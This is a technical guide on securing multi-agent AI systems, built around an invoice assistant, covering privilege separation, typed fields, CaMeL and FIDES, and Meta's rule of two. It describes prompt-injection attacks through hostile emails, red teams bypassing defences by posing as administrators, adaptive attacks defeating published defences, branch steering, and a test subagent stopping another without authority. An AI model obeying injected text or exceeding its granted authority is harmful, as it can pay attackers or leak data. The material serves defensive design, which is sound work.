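An expiry time is a poor substitute for withdrawing permission, because a task can end or change long before its credential expires. Surapani and colleagues suggest tying permission to the state of the task and limiting how many times an agent can use it. A payment grant could end after one successful payment, when the employee changes her request, or at a fixed time, whichever comes first.

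In the registry that Cai and colleagues propose, nobody can change a subagent's lists after its launch. This prevents an attacker from widening them, but it also means the company can't withdraw a single privilege without stopping the subagent and launching another. A registry that allowed deletions but not additions would avoid this problem and keep most of the protection.

### Subagents that outlive their supervisor

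Stopping a supervisor does not necessarily stop the subagents it launched. An employee who closes the invoice assistant might leave a code runner working with access to an invoice and the internet. Reid and colleagues recommend that a supervisor pass any stop order to its subagents, which would pass it to theirs. A supervisor that has crashed can't do this, so the harness should keep its own list of running agents and be able to stop them directly.

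Reid and colleagues also recommend a time limit for every agent and caps on the number of subagents, their calls to outside services and the computing resources they use. A ten-minute limit would still give an abandoned code runner up to ten minutes to upload an invoice. Withdrawing its network access when the supervisor stops would protect the company sooner.

The power to stop other agents also needs a policy check. In an OpenClaw test by Cai and colleagues, a main agent launched one subagent to report the price of bitcoin and another to update it every ten seconds. The first subagent stopped the second when told to, although it had no authority to do so. An attacker could use the same weakness to shut down an agent that monitors payments.

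Under the registry's rules, a subagent may stop only agents that it launched directly. Cai and colleagues instead describe a remedy in which the system holds one subagent's request to stop another and asks the parent of both to confirm it. This check would be less safe if the parent had read the same hostile email, and it would fail if the parent had already stopped. The harness should therefore be able to refuse such a request without consulting another agent, and a person should be able to stop any agent.

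## When a task needs a separate specialist

Each additional subagent needs its own grant, its own log entries and a reliable way to stop it, so a company should have a good reason for adding one. Two pieces of work should go to separate agents if they need materially different context or privileges, and to one agent otherwise.

### What counts as a material difference

Any two jobs require slightly different privileges. The difference is material when an agent doing one job could cause serious harm with a privilege that only the other job requires. Adding up the month's invoices takes a calculator and writing the summary doesn't, but one agent can safely do both.

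An agent that does two jobs keeps the privileges for one while it works on the other. If it opens email attachments and pays invoices, it can send payments while it reads text from strangers. Some harms require privileges from both jobs, so a designer should also consider what the agent could do with the two sets together.

These questions will settle most cases:

| Question | Example from the invoice assistant |
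|---|---|
| Does one job read text from outsiders while the other can take consequential actions? | Opening attachments; sending payments |
| Does one job handle confidential data while the other can send data outside the company? | Looking up payment records; checking exchange rates online |
| Can only one of the jobs do something irreversible? | Drafting a payment; sending it |
| Do the jobs serve different principals? | Answering the accounts employee; answering a supplier |
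| Would material from one job crowd out or mislead the other? | Searching five years of old invoices; totalling this month's |

Two users of the same assistant, such as a warehouse worker and an accounts employee, can share one specialist definition, but each needs a separate running copy with its own permissions and memory.

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, an undated guide that mentions Claude Opus 4.5, recommends isolating a subtask in a separate agent if it produces more than roughly 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and most of them are irrelevant to the main task. In its example, a customer support agent needs some details of an order while diagnosing a fault. A separate agent reads the order history of more than 2,000 tokens and returns a summary of 50 to 100 tokens.

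### The four combinations

| Context | Privileges | Example | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Adding up invoices and writing the summary | Use one agent |
| Different | Same | Searching old emails for a missing invoice and summarising this month's | Split if it improves the work, but expect no extra security |
| Same | Different | Preparing a payment and sending it | Separate the privileged step and pass it only the details it needs |
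| Different | Different | Opening strangers' attachments and editing the supplier register | Use separate agents with separate logins |

Anthropic recommends that the agent that writes a piece of software also write the tests, because it already knows why it made each choice. Designers are often tempted to split work by job title, with one agent to plan, another to write and a third to review, even when these steps need the same context and privileges. In an experiment Anthropic describes with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

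Many coding subagents have different contexts but the same privileges. In one of OpenAI's examples for Codex, one agent maps the code affected by a proposed change and another looks for bugs. They have different instructions and run on different models, but both work in a read-only sandbox. Splitting the work may produce a better review, but it does not reduce what a hostile file could make either agent do.

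Tasks that need the same context but different privileges are the hardest to split between agents, because a handover can lose something important, such as a note that the company disputes part of an invoice. The loss is small when a few details fully describe the privileged action. A payment needs a supplier, an amount and an invoice number, so it is fairly easy to separate from the work of preparing it. A change to a large program may depend on hours of reading, and a second agent that only made the edits would miss much of the reasoning. One agent could instead read and edit the code inside a sandbox, and a separate step could publish the finished version.

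When subtasks need different context and different privileges, splitting them between agents helps both performance and security. The agent that opens attachments doesn't need information about how the supplier register works, and the agent that edits the register doesn't need access to everything strangers have sent. A post on Microsoft's community site similarly advises that agents that retrieve information should never change systems, and that irreversible operations should have to pass a check first.

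### When a second agent adds no security boundary

Suppose the company splits an agent into a planner and an executor, but gives both the same logins and the whole conversation. If agents *a* and *b* have identical privileges, then:

Own(a) ∪ Own(b) = Own(a)

Together, the two agents can do exactly what the original agent could. A hostile email in their shared conversation reaches both, and either can act on it.

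Splitting a task between two agents can help an attacker, who then has two chances instead of one. If each agent obeys a particular hostile instruction 5 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one obeys is 9.75 per cent. The chance is closer to 5 per cent if the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

If the accounts system instead pays only when both agents approve, neither can make a payment alone, so each has less power than the original agent. An attacker would have to mislead both, which would work only 0.25 per cent of the time if their mistakes were independent, but up to 5 per cent if they always made the same mistakes. The second agent is therefore more useful if it sees the invoice and the employee's request but not the email conversation that might have misled the first.

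Separate logins alone are not enough either, because a supervisor that can instruct both agents without a policy check has the same access as before.

Some designs separate privileges only in the agents' instructions. In another of OpenAI's Codex examples, an agent uses a browser to investigate a fault in a web page. Its instructions forbid it to edit the application's code, but its sandbox lets it write to the workspace.

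### What several agents gain

Anthropic and Google have both measured whether several agents outperform one. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a supervisor that plans a search, launches subagents to investigate different aspects at the same time, and combines their findings. On an internal test of research questions, a Claude Opus 4 supervisor with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Claude Opus 4 alone by 90.2 per cent. One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed, while the supervisor divided the task among its subagents and succeeded.

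Anthropic doesn't give the underlying scores or say that the two systems were allowed the same amount of computation. Token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, and Anthropic attributes the success of multi-agent systems mainly to their using enough tokens. These systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and single agents about four times as many, so the multi-agent systems used nearly four times as many as single agents. The later guide gives a ratio of three to ten. Some of the 90.2 per cent gain may therefore come from extra tokens that a single agent could also have used.

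In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study led by Google researchers, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to control for this. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They kept the tools and prompts the same and capped the total number of steps, so that a group of agents could not do better just by taking more steps. The table shows how two of the arrangements compared with a single agent. The changes are relative, so a rise from 40 to 50 per cent would appear as +25.

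| Task | One agent's success rate (per cent) | Change with a supervisor and subagents (per cent) | Change with agents that never communicate (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | +80.8 | +57 |
| Web browsing | 31.8 | +0.2 | −35 |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | −1.2 | −11 |
| Fixing software | 52.2 | −3.1 | −14.9 |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | −19.2 | +1.7 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | −50.3 | −70.0 |

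Across all tasks and arrangements, including two in which agents could message one another as peers, the average change was −0.3 per cent. The differences for software and command-line tasks may be partly due to chance, because each combination was tested on only 20 problems.

The financial and Minecraft tasks are the two extremes because they differ in how easily the work can be divided. In the financial tasks, one subagent could read company filings while another followed regulatory news and a third assessed the effect on operations. In Minecraft, a single agent could make an item by looking up the recipe, moving the material into place and crafting it. The supervisor assigned the recipe and the inventory to separate agents, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

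Web browsing is the task closest to Anthropic's, yet the supervisor arrangement barely improved results there. The cap on steps may be the reason, but the questions and models also differed. The cap does not seem to have equalised token use. Kim and colleagues estimate that a supervisor and its subagents had an overhead of 285 per cent, which they interpret as extra tokens, although elsewhere they say total tokens were matched.

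#### Will better models need fewer specialists?

Kim and colleagues found that extra agents help less when a single agent already does well, and tend to lower the score once the single agent's success rate is above about 45 per cent. The trend was statistically significant, but the 45 per cent figure is doubtful because it depends on another estimate that could easily be zero. The command-line tasks were an exception, since the single agent scored well below 45 per cent and adding a supervisor still made the results worse.

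Their statistical model picked the best arrangement for 87 per cent of the combinations held back for testing. It predicted actual scores much less well, explaining 37 per cent of the variation. A simpler version that used only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36 per cent, so detailed measurements of how the agents coordinated added little.

If the trend holds, splitting work between agents will improve performance less as models get better. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may already overstate how often a second agent helps. Anthropic also expects its thresholds to change, and notes that single agents can now work longer because software can condense their earlier context.

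The security reasons for using a separate specialist will not weaken in the same way. A better model may be harder to mislead, but an agent with a payment login can still pay the wrong supplier. The study gave every arrangement the same tools, so it did not test the effect of dividing privileges. A company that separates payments from email for security should not expect better summaries and may get slightly worse ones.

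### The case for one agent

Yan (2025) argued in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* that splitting work makes agents unreliable. Yan works at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In his example, a supervisor is building a copy of the game Flappy Bird and gives the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros, and the second makes a bird that moves wrongly. The supervisor then has to combine two pieces that don't fit together.

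Copying the user's original request to both subagents would help only a little, because much of what they need to know emerged during the supervisor's own work. Even with the full history, they might choose incompatible visual styles, since neither can see the other's work. Yan concluded that agents should share their full history, not just individual messages, and that every action contains unstated decisions that can conflict with another agent's. He recommended having a single agent work through the task in order, with another model condensing the history if it grows too long.

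Anthropic had similar difficulties with its research system. Early versions launched as many as 50 subagents for a simple question. When a supervisor gave subagents a vague request to research the semiconductor shortage, one studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Clearer task descriptions reduced such failures. This kind of omission can become a security fault if the supervisor doesn't say that a task is read-only.

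Using several agents doesn't necessarily save time. Anthropic reports that running searches in parallel cut research time by up to 90 per cent for complex questions, but the comparison is with its own earlier agents, which searched one step at a time. According to the later guide, systems with several agents often take longer overall than a single agent because they do much more computation. In the 2025 system, the supervisor also had to wait for every subagent in a group to finish, so one slow search could hold up everything.

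#### One writer with several advisers

Ten months later, Yan partly changed his mind. In *Multi-Agents* (2026), he reports that Cognition now uses several agents successfully when only one makes changes and the others contribute information or advice. He still considers groups of agents that all make changes at once impractical for most work.

His clearest example is a reviewer that checks Devin's code. It finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, about 58 per cent of them severe. The reviewer works best when it has not seen the conversation that produced the code, because it has less to distract it and can question a bad instruction from the user that Devin followed. Devin then decides which of the reported bugs to fix, using what it knows about the user's wishes. Cognition, which sells the reviewer, gives no figures for false alarms or for a reviewer that shares Devin's context,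 so its figures don't measure how much the fresh context contributes.

In another experiment, Cognition let a cheaper model consult a stronger one. This worked well when both models were strong, but poorly when the cheaper model was too weak to detect when it needed help. Cognition found it best to send the stronger model the whole conversation, because the cheaper model was bad at choosing what to include.

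Devin can also launch and supervise other Devins, though getting this to work took considerable effort. Supervisors gave overly detailed instructions about code they did not know well, and assumed that their subagents had all the knowledge they had. Subagents did not share discoveries that would have helped other agents unless developers arranged for it.

Yan's original advice to share everything conflicts with the security case for separation, because any hostile text that one agent read would reach all the others. The later pattern is easier to make safe, because advisers that only read need few privileges and the harness can give write access to a single agent. But that agent receives all the advisers' reports, so it may still read untrusted text and have the power to act on it. This may be acceptable for sandboxed code that a person will review before release, but it would be a poor design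 for payments.

### Published criteria for splitting work

Among the large vendors' guides, Microsoft's *Single agent or multiple agents*, introduced in December 2025, is the most explicit about security. The table compares it with Anthropic's guide and OpenAI's documentation for Codex subagents.

| | Anthropic | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | One agent | One agent, unless the work meets one of the criteria below | Codex launches subagents only when the user asks |
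| Reasons to use several | Irrelevant context, parallel work, specialisation | Security or compliance boundaries, several teams, planned growth | Highly parallel work, such as exploring a large program |
| Security boundary as a reason | Not one of its three main reasons | Yes, from the start | Not stated, though several example agents are read-only |
| Splitting by role | Often counterproductive | Not justified by roles alone | One clear job for each agent, with tools to match |

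Microsoft's security criterion follows from the principle of least privilege. A single agent needs permission for everything it might have to do, so an agent with broader work has more privileges at any moment. Microsoft recommends separate agents where rules require strict data isolation, or where different security classifications need separate processing. Its example is a financial company in which one agent prepares transactions and another validates them.

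Microsoft expects such a design to contain a breach within one agent, but it can do so only if the agents have different privileges and something limits what they can ask of one another. The guide also acknowledges that every extra agent adds credentials to manage and points at which data passes between agents.

The other two criteria, separate teams and planned growth, are weaker. Separate teams may want to update their agents independently, but a team can often maintain its own tools or instructions within a shared agent. Microsoft suggests that a system with more than three to five distinct functions will benefit from a modular design, but it gives no measurements to support that number. Planned growth is a particularly poor reason to add privileged agents now, because their logins will exist before anyone needs them.

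A validating agent must also be able to block the actions it rejects. Microsoft's *AI agent orchestration patterns* describes a "maker-checker loop", in which one agent proposes something and another criticises it until the result is good enough. This improves quality, but it protects a payment only if the first agent cannot pay without the second's approval. Anthropic warns that checking agents often approve work after only one or two tests pass. It recommends giving them specific criteria and telling them to try inputs that should fail.

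Some problems that seem to require a specialist can be solved more simply. Anthropic finds that agents often struggle to choose among 20 or more tools, but a search feature that loads tools only when needed can cut token use by up to 85 per cent and improve tool selection. Microsoft similarly advises improving how an agent retrieves documents before concluding that the agent has too much data to handle. These remedies reduce clutter in the agent's context but don't change its privileges, so they suit cases where context is the only problem.

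Under the separation test, the invoice assistant should keep its separate payment specialist. The supervisor currently reads email from strangers and can also call the payment specialist, so the company should move all email reading to the mail reader, which cannot call other agents. Adding up the amounts needs neither a separate context nor a dangerous privilege, so a calculator tool for the supervisor could replace the code runner, which has access to the open internet.

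## How to separate specialists with different privileges

Moving email reading from the supervisor to the mail reader helps the company only if hostile text can't then reach an agent that can make payments. Programmers solved a similar problem two decades ago for servers that have to read whatever strangers send them.

### Privilege separation in OpenSSH

OpenSSH is a program for logging in to a computer remotely. Its server accepts data from anyone on the internet, but it also needs superuser privileges (control of the whole machine) to check passwords and open sessions. When the same process handled incoming data and the privileged tasks, one programming error could let a stranger take over the machine.

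Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, describe how they split the server in two. A large part reads everything that arrives over the network and has no special privileges. It cannot even open the server's files, because it can see only an empty folder. A small part, the monitor, has the privileges. The large part can send the monitor only a few fixed requests, such as:

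- check whether a user name is valid
- check whether a password is correct
- sign a value with the server's secret key.

The monitor returns the answer or the signature, but never the password file or the key. It also tracks the login's progress. At first it accepts only two kinds of request, then only a check of the user name, and only after that a check of the password. It accepts some requests just once, and it shuts down if it receives a request not allowed at that stage. This leaves very little that an attacker who takes over the large part can request.

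After a user logs in, the large part needs that user's privileges. The monitor ends the old process and starts a new one under the user's account to continue the session. An agent system could do the same by replacing the old agent with a new one that receives only a few checked values. The new agent then wouldn't have a stranger's email in its context when it gets its new privileges.

About 68 per cent of the code, including outside libraries, now ran without special privileges, and the monitor was only 900 lines out of roughly 26,000. Provos and colleagues examined five serious errors in OpenSSH and a library it used, and concluded that the split contained all of them. This is good evidence because some of the errors were discovered only after they had built the new version. The split barely slowed logins, which typically took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775.

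### Why the privileged part should not be a language model

OpenSSH is safer than the invoice assistant because its privileged part is short, ordinary code, and the part exposed to strangers can send it only a few kinds of request. It doesn't matter that OpenSSH gives the privileges to the parent process rather than the child, while the invoice assistant's payment specialist can do more than its supervisor.

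A payment specialist built on a language model lacks the protections of OpenSSH's monitor. It accepts any message, whereas the monitor has a table of permitted requests. Nobody can audit the specialist by reading 900 lines of code, as they can with the monitor. The monitor also shuts down after a forbidden request, but a supervisor can reword an improper request and send it to the specialist again.

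Extra instructions or a second model don't provide the missing guarantee. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the company's red team, which attacks systems to find their faults, routinely got past both, often just by claiming to be an administrator or to be debugging. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, summarises a study in which researchers tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most defences had reported success rates near zero.

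The login for sending payments should belong to a small program that contains no model. An agent can help prepare a payment, but only by filling in that program's form.

### Patterns that keep reading apart from acting

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and can use tools, but never receives text from outsiders. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. The harness stores the quarantined model's answer under a name, such as "address 1", and gives the privileged model only the name. When the privileged model calls a tool to send a message to "address 1", the harness fills in the real address.

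*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) includes this pattern among six meant to ensure that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any consequential action.

| Pattern | How information flows | What hostile text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | A model turns the request into one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if the text is in the results |
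| Plan, then execute | A model fixes the list of tool calls before it sees any outside text | The details of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about its own document |
| Dual model | A model without tools reads the text, and the planning model handles the result only by name | The stored result |
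| Code, then execute | A model writes a program, which calls tools and models without tools | The values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The harness removes the user's request before a model writes the reply | The search made from that request |

One of their examples resembles the invoice assistant. An agent has to find the month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. At worst, the agent sends a hostile file to the accounts department, which the file's author could also have achieved by writing a convincing invoice.

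Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue for these patterns through ten case studies but do not measure how well the patterns work. They doubt that general-purpose agents can give reliable guarantees with current models, so the patterns suit agents with a narrow job.

#### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL, which Ji and colleagues attacked by altering an ID in a message, extends the dual-model pattern. Its planning model writes a complete program from the user's request alone. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program, calls the quarantined model where needed, and limits where data may go.

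FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), instead plans one step at a time, hides the tools' output from the planning model, and labels data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that such labels usually record whether data is trusted and whether it is secret. A value computed from several others takes the strictest of their labels. For example, an invoice total is untrusted if any of its amounts came from a stranger's email, and a rule can then forbid paying it without confirmation.

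Both systems prevent untrusted text from changing the sequence of actions. If the employee asks for a summary, no email can add a payment to the program. But an email can still affect the values the program uses, unless another rule covers them. Neither system handles requests well when the steps are in the untrusted text, such as when a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in an attachment.

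The harness also has to block any call that isn't in the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found that an ordinary agent loop did not reliably follow the structure of a plan it was given.

#### Typed fields in place of free text

Sometimes the acting agent has to know what the untrusted text contains. For example, an agent that fixes software bugs needs to know what users have reported.

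*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) limits what the quarantined agent can return to four forms: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list the designer wrote in advance. None of these has room for an instruction. The design also caps the length of any list of values, since an attacker might otherwise spell out a message in numbers. In the paper's online shopping agent, the quarantined agent reads each customer review and returns two numbers, which rate how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is.

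Jacob and colleagues built agents for shopping, scheduling and bug fixing, and no attack succeeded against any of the three. The study that Willison describes is a reason to suspect results of zero, but this one doesn't depend only on attackers failing to find the right wording, because the software passes on only a number, whatever an email says. The guarantee doesn't cover false information, which they left outside their study, so a malicious review can still get its product a score of ten.

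### What separation costs in completed tasks

How much utility a system loses by separating specialists depends mainly on whether the designer or the planning model can foresee the steps. FIDES completed a wide range of tasks on the AgentDojo benchmark with a reported "modest loss in utility". AgentDojo tasks, much like the invoice assistant's, use a fixed set of tools with predictable outputs.

CaMeL needs much larger plans for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to these agents. Because the planning model isn't allowed to see the screen, it has to plan in advance for everything that might appear there. A quarantined model then looks at the screen and answers narrow questions, such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and the interpreter follows the matching branch of the plan. The average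 plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches for AgentDojo.

On OSWorld, a set of realistic computer tasks, the system kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. Small open models improved by up to 19 per cent, perhaps because the planning instructions helped them. When Foerster and colleagues allow several attempts at a task, they count it as solved if any attempt succeeds, so those scores are an upper bound on what a user would get.

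They also identified an attack that still works despite the separation, which they call branch steering. A misleading image or button on a web page causes the quarantined model to give a false answer, and the interpreter then follows a branch that is in the plan but suits the attacker. For example, the agent might click an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice. They tried two defenses, comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking an independent model for a second opinion, and built an attack against the weak point of each. They left out the data rules used in CaMeL and FIDES because a click has no fixed meaning for such a rule to test. Data rules are much more practical for the invoice assistant, because a payment does have a fixed meaning.

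### Meta's rule of two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quicker test for a design. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three and the agent can't restart with a fresh context, Meta requires human approval or another reliable check. An agent may switch pairs during a session if the switch breaks the path an attack would need. For example, it could browse the web, permanently lose the ability to send anything, and then open internal files.

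Willison, whose "lethal trifecta" inspired the rule, liked it because it covers harmful changes as well as stolen data. But he objected that Meta's diagram labeled the combination of untrustworthy input and the power to change things "safe", even though an agent with both can do damage without access to anything private. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" was meant to include any system that matters, so an agent without access to them could change things only somewhere harmless, such as a sandbox. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reading makes the rule consistent, but applying it depends mostly on deciding which systems matter.

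Meta reports no measurements and warns that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. Meta also states the rule for one agent at a time. Under that reading, the original invoice supervisor seems to pass because none of its own tools changes anything. In a hierarchy, the rule should therefore cover everything an agent can reach, including through its subagents.

### A procedure for separating specialists

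These ideas can be combined into a design procedure, which works best in this order:

1. List every action the system could take, and rank the actions by the harm they could do. Include actions the task doesn't need, because each is a candidate for removal.
2. Group the remaining actions by privilege, keeping the irreversible ones apart. "Payments" sounds like one job, but looking up a payment and sending one carry very different risks.
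3. Give each group its own login and its own memory. If two groups have to share either, treat them as one group when assessing what they can reach.
4. Write down which agent may call which, in both directions, and have the harness refuse all other calls.
5. Replace free text with typed fields wherever information passes from an agent that reads strangers' text to one that can act.
6. Put each irreversible action behind the principal's confirmation, on a page that the harness builds without using an agent's own description.

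Starting with harm keeps a designer from making the common mistake of drawing the agents first and then giving each one whatever login is convenient. The fifth step follows the fourth because a designer has to know which connections exist before deciding what may travel along them.

The company still needs a grant for each task and a policy check to enforce it, because a valid login alone doesn't determine which actions are allowed. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the same point.

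### The redesigned invoice assistant

Ranking the invoice assistant's actions by harm gives this result:

| Possible harm | Actions | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Money lost for good | Send a payment | Give to a program without a model |
| Private information exposed | Read invoices; look up payment records | Give to two separate agents |
| Very little | Add up amounts; write the summary | Leave with the supervisor |
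| Serious, with no benefit to the task | Use the open internet; run any code; read the rest of the inbox | Remove |

The new design has three agents and two ordinary programs:

| Component | What it can do | Credential | Network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Request invoice records; ask about a payment; use a calculator; write the summary | None | None |
| Mail reader | Fill in one invoice record | None | None |
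| Payment specialist | Look up payment records; give an answer from a fixed list | Read-only accounts login | Accounts system only |
| Mail program | Fetch messages from the invoices folder | Read-only login for that folder | Mail server only |
| Payment program | Send one payment for each confirmed invoice | Accounts login with payment rights | Accounts system only |

The harness starts a fresh mail reader for each message, so a hostile email can't affect the record of another supplier's invoice. The software that opens attachments also runs in the mail reader's sandbox. One of the OpenSSH errors was in an outside library that processed data from the network, and a library that opens documents could have a similar fault.

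The supervisor can call the mail reader, through the mail program, and the payment specialist. Neither of them can call anyone, and no agent can launch another. To propose a payment, the supervisor picks an invoice from the month's list. The harness then assembles these fields and sends them to both the payment specialist and the payment program:

| Field | Type | Who supplies it | Check before payment |
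|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Number | Harness | The task allows this payment |
| Invoice | Number assigned when the message arrived | Supervisor, from the month's list | The company has not already paid it |
| Supplier | An entry in the supplier register | Mail reader | The supplier is active |
| Amount | Whole number of cents | Mail reader | It is above zero and below a limit |
| Currency | Dollars, euros or pounds | Mail reader | It matches the supplier's entry |
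| Status | Ordinary, credit note, disputed or needs a person | Mail reader | It is ordinary |
| Printed invoice number | Stored text that the supervisor and payment specialist cannot read | Mail reader | It is short and has only letters, digits and hyphens |

There is no field for notes, and none for a bank account because the payment program takes the account from the supplier register. The printed invoice number can't be a plain number because suppliers use letters in it. The payment program needs it as a reference for the bank, but the supervisor and the payment specialist don't, so the harness handles it like a stored value in the dual-model pattern.

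The payment specialist still uses a model, because payment records can be untidy and one transfer may cover three invoices. But it can return only "unpaid", "already paid" or "needs a person". It can't change the amount, since the payment program has its own copy of the fields.

If the answer is "unpaid" and every check passes, the payment program shows the employee the supplier's registered name, the amount and the original invoice, then sends the money once she confirms. During a read-only summary, the program rejects the request when it checks the task field, without prompting her.

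#### What remains reachable

The original supervisor could take six kinds of action outside a read-only summary. The redesign leaves less:

| Action outside the authorised set | After the redesign |
|---|---|
| Read any other message in the inbox | Only older messages in the invoices folder, as records |
| Open any other attachment | Only older attachments in that folder, as records |
| Look up any other payment record | Still possible |
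| Send payments | Refused during a summary |
| Run any other code | Removed |
| Exchange data with any internet address | Removed |

A grant that covers only the current month would exclude the older messages. The payment lookups are harder to narrow, because the accounts system may not be able to restrict a login to particular records. Neither kind of extra access is very dangerous here, since the supervisor can send what it learns only to the employee.

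A stranger's text can still reach the supervisor if the employee pastes an email into her request. The supervisor might then follow instructions in the email, but it could only look up records, propose a payment and mislead the employee in the summary.

The employee can also lose information that doesn't fit any field, such as a discount for early payment offered in a covering email. The mail reader can mark such a message as needing a person, and the harness can then show it to the employee without passing it through the supervisor. If a third of the messages needed this, the company would have to add more fields or accept that the assistant saves less work.

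#### A false amount in a valid field

Typed fields block instructions but not false values. Suppose a registered supplier is owed $1,200 and sends an invoice for $9,000, or hides text in a genuine-looking invoice that leads the mail reader to record the wrong figure. The amount passes the check because it is a whole number of cents and below the limit. The mail reader might also choose the wrong supplier from the register, and that entry would pass too.

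The design does limit who can profit, because the money can go only to a registered account. Changes to bank details in the register therefore need their own confirmation, preferably through a phone number the company already had on file.

The best check on the amount is a source that the email's sender cannot influence. The payment program could compare the invoice with the purchase order and the record of what was delivered. Having a second model read the same invoice is less useful, since both models may accept the same false figure. If there is no purchase order, the company depends on the employee to compare the form with the original invoice. She can miss an inflated bill, a risk that existed before AI agents.

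### How separation breaks down

A design can be sound on paper and still fail because its parts are connected somewhere else.

If the mail reader can write to a folder that the payment specialist reads, free text can bypass the typed fields. The danger is greater if the folder holds settings or startup files. NVIDIA warns that an agent with no command tool can still get code to run by writing to a file that another program later executes. Each agent should therefore have its own workspace, and the operating system should block it from writing anywhere else.

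**Shared accounts.** When several agents share a service account, a developer who adds payment rights for one agent gives them to all the others. It also matters who can reach the agent. NVIDIA's red team found several agents that held individual users' logins but answered anyone on the company's internal network. In the invoice assistant, that would let the warehouse worker use the accounts employee's login.

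A list of approved commands only weakly restricts a general code runner if it includes running a project's tests or installing a package, because both run code that somebody else may have written. That code can then read any password the code runner can reach. Cutting off the network does not fully solve this. NVIDIA's testers still obtained credentials by getting agents to reveal them in the chat. A company that needs a code runner should give it no passwords and no route to the payment program.

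**Permissions can widen over time.** Somebody gives the mail reader internet access to fetch an invoice from a supplier's website, and nobody removes it afterwards. Somebody else adds a notes field because the employee misses the covering emails. Each change is reasonable, but together they restore the path from a stranger's email to the payment specialist and let the mail reader send invoices out. The supply of new tools makes it more tempting to add permissions. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that take actions.

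By default, DelegateGuard (Tran-Truong et al.) requires confirmation from the user, or a rule set by the organisation, before a grant can include a new outside destination, and it blocks unlabelled data from leaving. The company could require the same approval for new logins, new connections between agents and new text fields. It should also recalculate the supervisor's reach after each change and compare it with the previous list, because the notes field would look harmless to anyone who reviewed only that field.
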